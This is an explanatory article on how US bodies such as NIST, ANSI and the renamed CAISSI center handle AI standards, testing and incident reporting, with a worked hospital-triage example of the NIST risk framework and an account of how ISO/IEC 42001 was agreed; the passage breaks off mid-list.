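# National standards bodies in AI safety evaluation and incident reporting in the United States

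## Who writes standards, runs tests and collects incident reports in the United States

A national standards body is the organisation through which a country sets technical standards and helps write international ones. The British Standards Institution and Germany's DIN each publish their country's standards and hold its seat in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation with one member per country. The United States divides this work among several organisations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a public laboratory in the Department of Commerce, researches measurement and publishes advice but has no regulatory power. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, holds the American seat in ISO but does not write standards. A few hundred private organisations, most of them tied to one industry or profession, write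 them.

Work on artificial intelligence (AI) is divided in the same way. Private committees write the standards. A small center inside NIST tests advanced models with help from security agencies, government laboratories and universities. Reports of AI failures go to whichever regulator or security agency covers the activity, or to databases that researchers keep, and some are not collected at all.

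### Five products that are easy to confuse

An American document called a "standard" may be mandatory or voluntary. Five different products have overlapping names, and an ordinary car has an example of each.

- A regulation is a rule that a public authority issues under a statute and can enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, requires front airbags in new cars. Confusingly, it calls such rules Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards.
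- A consensus standard is a document of agreed requirements or methods that a standards organisation adopts under rules of openness, balance and appeal. The "5W-30" on a bottle of engine oil is a viscosity grade from a standard of SAE International, a private engineering society. SAE cannot force an oil company to use its grades. They stick because carmakers and mechanics rely on them.
- A guideline is voluntary advice from an agency. NHTSA advises parents to keep children in the back seat through age 12, and a parent who ignores this breaks no federal rule.
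- A measurement method is a procedure for getting a result that other people can reproduce. NHTSA puts dummies in cars and runs the cars into walls to measure what a collision does to a body. Somebody still has to decide how much injury is too much, and the test cannot settle that.
- An incident report is an account of one particular event. A driver whose airbag failed can file a complaint with NHTSA, and enough similar complaints can lead to an investigation and a recall.

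Voluntary standards and guidelines can become mandatory. A regulator can cite a consensus standard in a rule, which makes the standard binding on everyone the rule covers. Congress can also make a standard compulsory, as it did for toymakers in 2008 with one from ASTM International, another private organisation. The White House budget office can order federal agencies to follow a NIST guideline that stays optional for everyone else. The text may stay the same in each case, so whether it is binding depends on who has adopted it and with what power.

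Most of what the federal government has produced on AI testing so far is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guideline on measuring uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the other resources they have. ("SI" is the federal government's new term for AI.) NIST is taking comments on the draft until February 22, 2027. It has also issued a set of key practices for handling incidents during model training or evaluation, which is a guideline and does not record any incidents. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported on NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a service that grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the platform.

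An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and is not one of the five. It affects companies only through what agencies do in response. The most important one for AI testing is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts AI with cars, which government researchers crash, analysing the data, sharing it with the public and using it to prescribe national standards. NHTSA also collects drivers' complaints. No federal agency combines those jobs for AI in general. NIST can measure but cannot prescribe standards, and the agencies with powers of compulsion mostly have authority over one sector or one kind of harm.

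### Why there is no single national standards body

The American system of privately written standards is older than the laws that now support it. Engineering societies and trade associations were already writing standards for steel and machinery in the nineteenth century. Congress founded NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, in 1901 to maintain weights and measures, and left product standards to these private groups. By 1918 the engineering societies were interfering with each other's work, so five of them set up a coordinating committee, which later became ANSI.

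ANSI still mostly coordinates standards work. It accredits the organisations that write standards, checks that they follow fair procedures and approves the results as American National Standards. It is the US member of ISO under an ISO rule that admits the body most representative of standardisation in each country. Congress never awarded ANSI that seat, but NIST recognises ANSI's role in a memorandum of understanding with it.

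The main law on the government's side is the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and rules. The act also directs NIST to coordinate the standards work of federal, state and local government with that of the private sector. The act imposes no duty on companies to follow standards.

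OMB explains how agencies should apply this preference in Circular A-119, which it revised in 1998 to fit the act and again in 2016. The circular defines a consensus body as one with open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and decisions by general agreement. It also encourages agencies to send staff to private committees, where they take part as equals and should avoid dominating.

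Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of that year's defence bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2021. The act gave NIST's work on AI its own legal basis. It directed NIST to support technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, including ways to test for bias, and gave it two years to produce a risk-management framework for organisations to use voluntarily. NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The act does not let NIST impose AI standards.

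A good part of NIST's job is coordination. On a web page from spring 2024, NIST describes itself as the federal AI standards coordinator and chair of the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy, which has an AI working group. The group helps align government and private positions on international AI standards. This process relies on persuasion and is roughly the closest thing the United States has to a national voice on the subject.

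There is a reasonable case for having private bodies write standards. The people who make a product usually know most about it, and their employers pay for the committee work. But no one has a duty to write a standard that the public needs and no industry wants, and the process takes time. Until private bodies agree on a standard, agencies have none to use under the 1995 act. This has been the case for much of AI safety testing, where NIST's guidelines tend to fill the gap.

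### The agencies, laboratories and universities

Two units inside NIST do most of its AI work, and outsiders often confuse them. The Information Technology Laboratory is the older and broader one. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) lists among its aims changing how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems and strengthening the American position in AI standards. The other unit, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evaluates the most capable American and foreign models and writes guidelines on how to evaluate them. According to ABC News, its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

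The center is too small to judge every danger itself, and its remit covers only unclassified evaluations. Judging whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, for example, requires knowledge of nerve agents, much of which is secret. The center therefore chairs a task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). In March 2026 NIST listed the other members as the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

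Several of these names recur throughout the subject:

- The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, among them Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons. They have the secret knowledge and the supercomputers that a civilian testing center lacks.
- Federally funded research and development centers are organisations that a university, company or non-profit runs for the government under a long-term contract. Most of the Energy laboratories have this legal form. So do several centers that MITRE, a non-profit, operates. In December 2025 MITRE (2025) announced that it would also run two new AI centers with NIST, one for manufacturing productivity and one for protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.
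- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helps to defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, and takes in reports of cyber incidents.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects military and intelligence systems. It publishes security guidance, some of it on AI, but most of its work is classified.
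- University groups supply test methods and people. NIST's slides name Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois among the center's partners, beside non-profits such as METR, which tests AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats.

The agreements behind that last group give the center access to private benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and let it share improved versions. More than 290 further organisations have signed up through a research consortium. The center's agreements with AI developers cover more sensitive matters. They provide access to models before and after release, confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers may try to break a model's safeguards. All of these arrangements are voluntary, and a developer that chooses not to sign has no obligation under these agreements to give anyone access.

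### Three names for one center

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced it in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. Its original task was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks. By 2024 the institute described its field as AI safety across a wide range of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights.

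President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In June of that year his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives his reason: "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and innovators would no longer be held back by them. The statement sets the center six tasks. It is to

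- develop guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
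- look for security holes, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence parts of the government;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the center a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That seems fair for the testing, since the center stayed in NIST, kept working through voluntary agreements and went on evaluating dangerous capabilities. But individual rights dropped out of the list of concerns, and the last task, lobbying against other countries' rules, is unusual for a measurement laboratory. The emphasis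 on competition had grown further by March 2026, when NIST's slides listed five focus areas for the center: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, the contest with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The slides still show a full programme of tests for cyber, chemical and biological risk, so the focus areas are probably a better guide to how the center presented itself than to its staff's daily work.

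The center's third name arrived in autumn 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was already using "CAISSI" on October 12, in a story about plans to have three senior officials report to the White House. The mission hardly changed this time. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's own web page, lists the same six tasks as the 2025 statement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The one substantive edit removes both references to the Information Technology Laboratory, and the center now works with "NIST staff" on voluntary and international standards. This could reflect a looser tie between the two units or just an effort to shorten the text.

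Commerce secretaries chose the first two of these names by announcement, and Lutnick rewrote the center's mission the same way. The National AI Initiative Act assigns NIST its standards work but does not mention a testing center of this kind, so the center's purpose is much easier to change than NIST's.

### "SI" in place of "AI"

The center's latest name follows a change in federal vocabulary. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the change to July 2025, when Trump complained that he could not stand the word "artificial". On September 22, 2026, he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would say "super intelligence" from then on. A week later he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the executive branch must use "Super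 Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, and "will not acknowledge" the older terms wherever the policy applies.

Trump's order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (SI), but the new term covers whatever federal law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The National AI Initiative Act defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. Agencies must use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute.

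This can mislead readers of the research literature, where "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI far better than humans at nearly everything. In a federal document written after September 2026, "SI" can refer to a spam filter. An agency can therefore announce a guideline for "SI systems" without taking a view on whether superhuman machines exist.

It also splits the documents between two terms. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the institute's old AI topic page under a new title; staff last edited it the day after Trump signed the order, and it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor to that framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. The center's evaluation guidelines from earlier in the year have numbers such as NIST AI 800-2, while the November draft on uplift is NIST SP 2400-801, so finding the whole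 series requires searching under both terms. The statutes and Executive Order 14409 still use "artificial intelligence", and the private organisations that write the standards can too, since the renaming order binds only the executive branch.

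## Trustworthiness as a list of design criteria

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the best known of its AI guidelines. Congress ordered the voluntary framework in 2020, and it is meant for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. It defines trustworthiness by seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

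To illustrate these terms, suppose an emergency department is buying software to help with triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care). The software uses a patient's age, complaint, pulse and blood pressure to suggest one of five levels of urgency, and a nurse makes the decision.

### The seven characteristics

A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a particular use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A system can be reliable at one task and invalid for another. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that helped health systems pick patients for extra care. The software predicted future medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health systems were using cost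 as a stand-in for illness, and less had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so scores that predicted cost reliably were a poor guide to need. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other six characteristics, and includes under it accuracy and robustness (maintaining performance in varied circumstances).

A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. Safety is different from reliability, though the two are easy to confuse. A lift that stops between floors when a sensor trips has failed to do its job, but its passengers are safe. Triage software that goes blank whenever a reading is missing would also be unreliable, but it would be fairly safe as long as the nurses can manage without it.

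Resilience is the ability to withstand unexpected trouble, or to degrade gracefully and return to normal. Security includes resilience and adds protection against attackers, so that data stays confidential and the system stays intact and available. Software that keeps running through a power cut is resilient, but it is not secure if a thief can copy the patient records it holds.

Transparency is how much information people who deal with a system can get about it and its outputs. Accountability depends on transparency but also requires someone to answer for the results. A hospital could publish every detail of its triage software and still have no one responsible for fixing it when it goes wrong.

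NIST also separates explainability, which concerns the mechanism behind an output, from interpretability, which concerns what the output means for the person using it. An explanation of a triage score might list the readings that raised it, such as low blood pressure and a fast pulse. An interpretation would be that the patient may have sepsis and should see a doctor within minutes. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for NIST, bases this distinction on research into memory and decision-making. People tend to decide from the gist of a situation more than from its exact details, so a nurse could have a complete explanation and still not know what to do.

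Privacy overlaps with security, since both require a hospital to keep records away from people with no right to see them. But software can invade privacy without any breach. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, the framework's chapter on the characteristics, includes the risk that an AI system will infer private facts about someone. Triage software might work out from a teenager's symptoms that she is pregnant and display this where her mother can see it. NIST (2026) finished version 1.1 of its separate Privacy Framework in December 2026. *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new version addresses privacy risks from AI and automated decisions, including this kind of inference.

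Fairness is broader than the absence of bias. A hospital could remove the harmful biases from its software and still treat blind patients unfairly if they cannot use the check-in screen that supplies the data. NIST describes three kinds of bias: systemic (in institutions and society, and so in their data), computational and statistical (from unrepresentative samples, for example) and human-cognitive (in how people read an output). All three can occur without prejudice.

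### The four functions in one hospital

The second half of the framework groups what an organisation should do under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short statement of something that should be in place. Govern covers the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system.

The Govern function covers policies and responsibility. The hospital trains the nurses, names a senior doctor to answer for the software, and writes down who may override a score and how to retire the product. It also decides how much risk to accept. Suppose that nurses without the software underrate 12 of every 100 critically ill patients. The hospital requires the software to do no worse, both overall and for any sizeable group of patients.

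Much of this work produces documents. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025) matches NIST's categories to controls that companies already use. It links the opening Govern category to a control for publishing security and data-protection documentation. Such documents are useful, but a hospital could have a full set of them for a bad product.

Map is about context. The hospital records what the software is for (adults who walk in) and what it is not for (children, or trauma cases arriving by ambulance). It also lists who a mistake could harm, including patients who never use the software. A score that is too low could leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room, and one that is too high makes other patients wait longer. By then, the hospital should know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.

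The Measure function covers testing, and the vendor's own figures are not enough. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a warning tool from Epic, a large medical-records company, at a Michigan health system and found that it missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Our hospital therefore runs its software in the background for a few months and compares the results with the nurses' assessments. NIST recommends that people other than a model's builders verify it. Measure also contains separate checks for each of the seven characteristics, so the hospital tries to break into the software and asks nurses whether they understand its scores. The hospital finds that the software underrates 8 in 100 critically ill patients overall, but 20 in 100 of those who speak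 through an interpreter.

Manage means acting on the results. An organisation can reduce a risk, avoid it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. The hospital avoids the worst risk by switching the software off for patients who need an interpreter, and accepts the remaining risk for everyone else. It records that remaining risk and checks the error rates every month, since patients and diseases change. It also sets an error rate at which it will stop using the software altogether. If the vendor later offers a version for children, the hospital goes back to Map.

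### Conflicts between characteristics, and what NIST leaves open

The hospital wants to know whether the software is also worse for smaller groups, and here privacy conflicts with fairness. Suppose 40 patients a year speak a particular rare language and four of them are critically ill. One missed case moves the error rate for this group by 25 percentage points, so one year's figures are almost useless. The hospital could pool its records with those of other hospitals or keep them for longer, but either would make it easier to identify individual patients. It could also blur the data to protect them, but the error rate would then be even less accurate.

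NIST mentions this conflict and two others: between interpretability and privacy, and between interpretability and predictive accuracy. Analysis can show how large a trade-off is, but NIST does not say how to resolve it. That depends on "the values at play in the relevant context", and the organisation should make the choice openly and be able to justify it.

NIST also tells organisations to use human judgment in choosing the metrics for each characteristic and their threshold values. It does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. It says organisations should follow any law or professional rule that settles the matter, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves. In the example, the hospital chose the figure of 12 in 100, and another hospital could choose 15 and follow the framework equally well.

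Where severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks. This is the one fairly firm limit, but the organisation still judges whether it has reached that point.

Existing law fills some of the gaps in regulated industries. The *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a handbook for banks and insurers by the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts, ties "explainable" to the notices that lenders send to people they turn down, and "fair" to tests for lending discrimination. The consultants note that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule.

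### The ISO/IEC vocabulary and IEEE 7000

NIST took several of its definitions, including those of "reliable" and "safe", from a trustworthiness vocabulary that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2022, but it defines trustworthiness itself differently. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, so the characteristics that matter depend on the product and its stakeholders. NIST calls trustworthiness "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum" and gives a fixed list of seven characteristics, although it accepts that not all of them apply everywhere. The ISO/IEC definition is stricter in one respect, because it excludes expectations that nobody can verify.

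Standards bodies define some of the terms differently. A 2020 ISO/IEC technical report on testing AI systems defines interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works, and explainability as the level of understanding of how a system reached a given result. NIST uses "explainability" for a system's mechanism and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output, so a supplier and a hospital could use the same two words in a contract and expect different things.

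To help with such mismatches, NIST publishes "crosswalks", tables that match parts of its framework to parts of other documents. One of the earliest covers ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management. Another relates the seven characteristics to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to the European Union's then-proposed AI Act. NIST also planned one for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

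IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, contains no list of required characteristics. It is a process for working out which values a product should respect and building them in, and it applies to any system, with or without AI. A team using it on the triage software would

1. describe how the product will work and identify everyone it affects;
2. ask those people what they value, with prompts from three ethical traditions (the product's consequences, its effect on people's character, and their duties), and rank the answers;
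3. turn each important value into a requirement;
4. design the product to meet the requirements, and check that it does;
5. keep stakeholders informed throughout.

Patients might say that being left in pain with no information is degrading. "Dignity" then becomes a requirement that nobody waits without an explanation, and the designers add a prompt reminding the nurse to give one. A hospital working only from NIST's list could easily miss this, since a missing explanation is not a fault in the score. But a team conforms to IEEE 7000 by following the process, even if the resulting product is poor. The outcome also depends heavily on whom the team consults, and a company in a hurry may consult people who want what it was already planning to build.

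### What university groups added

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) began in 2023 with a $20 million award from the National Science Foundation and support from NIST. The University of Maryland leads it, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. Its researchers work on involving affected people in AI design, on methods and metrics, on how people make sense of AI systems, and on public participation in AI governance. Broniatowski, who wrote the NIST report on explainability, is one of its leaders.

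TRAILS focuses more than most technical work on the difference between a trustworthy system and one that people trust. A nurse may follow a bad score because it came from a computer, or ignore a good one after a single odd result. NIST similarly warns that people often see AI systems as more objective than humans, whether or not they are. Testing the software alone cannot detect misplaced trust or distrust, so researchers also have to study the people who use it.

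The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked more directly on the framework. Newman's *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) expands NIST's characteristics into 150 narrower properties and links them to stages of development. Later that year Barrett, Newman and colleagues published the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems (GPAIS) and Foundation Models*, which they have since updated. A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or setting.

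General-purpose models need their own profile because the framework's Map function starts from a system's intended use. The developer of a large language model cannot list all the uses that customers will find for it, and a hospital that builds triage software on the model cannot see how the developer trained it. The Berkeley profile therefore gives the developer the tasks that only the developer has the information or ability to do. Its priorities include identifying foreseeable misuse and possible catastrophic effects, testing with people who try to make the model misbehave, and setting thresholds for unacceptable risk before deciding whether to proceed. NIST and, for the most part, Berkeley leave the level of the thresholds to the organizations using their guidance, but the Berkeley profile makes it much harder to skip setting them.

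### NIST's own profiles and the revision

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's web page, dates its profile for generative AI to July 26, 2024. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and the profile covers twelve risks that it creates or makes worse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or stating false things confidently
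- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenised output
- poor arrangements between people and AI, such as over-reliance
- damage to the integrity of information, including misinformation
- weaker information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- opaque components from suppliers

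NIST pairs these with about 200 suggested actions, sorted under the four functions. If the hospital's vendor added a language model to summarise patients' notes, confabulation would become a safety problem, because the summary could list an allergy the patient does not have or omit a real one.

In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to NIST's website. The 2023 text has few explicit references to these topics. The clearest is a Govern category on giving priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". Misinformation and energy use come up much more in the generative AI profile, which the instruction does not name. The instruction also does not mention fairness or harmful bias.

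NIST kept the old framework in use while revising it, and began another profile under it. On April 7, 2026, it released a plan for guidance on critical infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as power and water. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) covers both ordinary information technology and the industrial control systems that run physical equipment. Sheh and Stanley expect operators to rely increasingly on AI, and argue that using it in such high-stakes settings depends on the systems being trustworthy. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) invited people in energy, water and transport to join a group to help shape the profile. At the end of September, NIST still listed the profile as a concept note.

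NIST opened the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 to public comment on December 9, 2026. Under NIST's numbering rules, a change in the first digit marks a major revision. The new version's emblem still shows the four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Version 1.0 remains the finished edition until NIST completes version 2.0.

### The objection that nobody can measure the criteria

Critics say that a list of words like "accountable" and "fair" is not much of a design standard, because nobody can check software against them the way engineers check a bolt against its specification. NIST concedes part of this. It lists the lack of agreement on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness as an open problem, and warns that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed. Laboratory results may not match what happens in real use. It is also hard to compare AI systems with people,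 because they do tasks differently.

One reply is that the characteristics vary a lot in how easily they can be measured. The hospital can count missed patients, and it can have someone try to break into the software. Interpretability is harder to measure, but the hospital can show nurses a score and ask what they would do next. Accountability is mostly about who has which duties, which an auditor can look up but not measure.

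A second reply is that some risks matter even when nobody can measure them. Under the framework, an organisation should document the risks it will not or cannot measure, and the Berkeley group tells developers to keep tracking the important ones. This is sensible, since dropping every unmeasured risk would favour the risks that are easiest to measure. But the documentation rule also lets an organisation record a serious risk as unmeasured and proceed anyway.

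The objection is therefore valid against any claim that a system has "passed" the list, since the framework has no passing score, but not against using the list as a set of things to look into. NIST also released the framework without evidence that organisations that use it end up with more trustworthy systems, and left evaluating its effectiveness to future work.

### The objection that choosing the list is political

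The Action Plan is good evidence for this objection. A new administration disliked certain topics and told a measurement laboratory to remove them, though no experiment had shown them to be irrelevant to risk. By March 2026 NIST was listing the revised framework among resources meant "to advance Administration priorities". Similar choices shaped the original framework. NIST's first draft, from March 2022, treated fairness, accountability and transparency as guiding principles, separate from technical characteristics such as accuracy. After public comment, NIST put them all in one list.

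In NIST's defence, Congress chose the list, as elected legislators do for most public standards. The National AI Initiative Act required NIST to define aspects of trustworthiness including explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness and bias. An action plan cannot amend a statute, so fairness will probably have to stay in the framework in some form, though NIST could say much less about it.

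Defining the criteria is political, as is choosing which ones to list. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that several reasonable tests of fairness usually cannot all hold at once. For example, if critical illness is twice as common in one group of patients as in another, the triage software that flags critically ill patients usually cannot pass all of these tests.

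| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Critically ill | 100 | 200 |
| Critically ill and flagged | 80 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| All flagged patients | 160 | 320 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Not critically ill, but flagged | 80 of 900 (9%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

The software catches the same share of critically ill patients in both groups, and a flag is equally likely to be right. Yet false alarms are more than twice as common among the patients in group B who are not critically ill. This follows from arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that is critically ill, *v* the share of flags that are correct and *m* the share of critically ill patients whom the software misses, then

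false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are equal across the groups but *p* differs, the false-alarm rate must differ too, unless the software makes no false alarms or catches nobody. The hospital must choose which kind of equality matters most, and it can't settle that by measurement.

The objection is largely correct, but it does not make the criteria arbitrary. The hospital's error rate for patients who need an interpreter would be high under any administration. Even if NIST dropped every mention of fairness, a hospital would still find the problem if it broke down its accuracy figures by type of patient, as the 2023 text suggests under "valid and reliable". The blind patient who cannot use the check-in screen is more likely to be overlooked, because the software's scores could be accurate for everyone who receives one.

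## How a technical standard for AI is agreed

NIST can revise a guideline such as its AI risk framework whenever it chooses, but a consensus standard needs the agreement of companies, agencies and often countries that have no authority over one another. The best-known example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations should manage the AI they build or use. It took just over four years from the first study to publication.

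ISO requires consensus, meaning general agreement with no sustained opposition on an important point from any major interest. A committee can therefore adopt a standard over some members' objections, but it has to try to resolve them first.

### The committee that decides the American vote

ISO and the IEC write their AI standards in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of their joint information technology committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. SC 42 first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Its members are countries, with one vote each. The United States has no extra votes, although in late 2024 an American chaired SC 42 and ANSI supplied its manager.

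An American company cannot vote in SC 42, but it can join INCITS/AI, the committee that decides how the United States will vote. This committee is the US "technical advisory group" for SC 42. It is part of INCITS, the International Committee for Information Technology Standards, a private standards organisation run by a trade association of technology companies.

ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025) requires these groups to be open to anyone in the country with a direct and material interest in the work. That includes companies, American branches of foreign companies, public agencies, and individual citizens and permanent residents. A group may charge fees but must have a procedure for reducing or waiving them.

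A technical position needs two-thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions. Members who vote no must give reasons and, if possible, suggest wording that would satisfy them. The committee must try to resolve each objection and tell the objector what it decided and why. It also reports unresolved objections to all members, who can then change their votes. ANSI sends the final position to ISO.

Anyone who thinks the committee broke its own rules has 15 working days to complain. If the reply is unsatisfactory, three people with no stake in the dispute hear the case and rule within 30 days, and the loser can appeal to ANSI. These appeals are about procedure, so a member can argue that the committee ignored an objection, but not simply that it got the science wrong. An appeal does not automatically stop the vote, because ISO's deadlines may not allow a delay.

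ANSI has a similar set of rules for the standards it approves as American National Standards. ANSI (2025) lists these minimum requirements for due process:

- openness to all directly and materially interested parties, without undue financial barriers
- no dominance by one company, person or type of interest
- a balance of interests
- efforts in good faith to avoid conflicts with existing standards
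- public notice of new projects
- prompt consideration of written views and objections
- evidence of consensus, including a vote
- a realistic way to appeal
- written procedures that interested parties can see

Some of these are weaker than they sound. The traditional test of balance is that no type of interest should have more than a third of the seats on a committee for a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. But balance is only something a committee "should" have, and a committee that lacks it has to look for more members but does not have to stop work. Nobody checks for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing. ANSI also approves only the process behind a standard and not its content, according to LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, an explanation by the institute behind the American laser-safety standards.

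### ISO/IEC 42001 from proposal to publication

An ISO/IEC standard normally goes through four rounds of voting or comment.

| Stage | What has to happen | Length of each round |
|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve, and at least five promise experts | 12 weeks |
| Committee draft | Countries send comments until the committee reaches consensus | 8 to 16 weeks |
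| Draft International Standard | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | Countries vote again under the same two tests | 8 weeks |

"Participating" countries are those that have signed up to work on the subject and must vote. Other ISO members can vote on the last two drafts. If 30 participating countries and no others voted on a draft, a result of 21 to 9 would pass the two-thirds test, but the draft would fail because more than a quarter of the votes were against it.

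A working group writes the text between votes. Countries nominate its experts, who speak for themselves and not for their governments. The experts accept or reject each change proposed in the comments. This can be a lot of work, and in October 2022 SC 42 set up a separate group on the logistics of resolving comments. A country that thinks SC 42 broke the rules can appeal to JTC 1, and then to the boards above it.

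In Tokyo in October 2019, the subcommittee SC 42 considered the idea for ISO/IEC 42001 and created an advisory group on a management standard for AI. In April 2020 it approved a study justifying the project, and that October it approved a project plan. The standard came out on December 18, 2023, almost four months late, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Information technology* (2023).

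That is 50 months from the advisory group, or 38 from the project plan. ISO usually gives projects a target of 18, 24 or 36 months, so this one was slow, but not unusually slow. One round at each of the four stages takes at least 40 weeks in total. Drafting and dealing with comments probably took most of the remaining time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about two years after SC 42 approved the plan.

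### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and what it does not test

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, like the ISO 9001 standard for quality that many factories follow. It covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and checks its own work. India adopted the text unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the requirements. If the maker of the hospital's triage software adopted the standard, it would have to

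1. write an AI policy, and give named roles the authority to carry it out;
2. decide which risks are acceptable, and assess its AI against those criteria;
3. assess how the software's use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and society;
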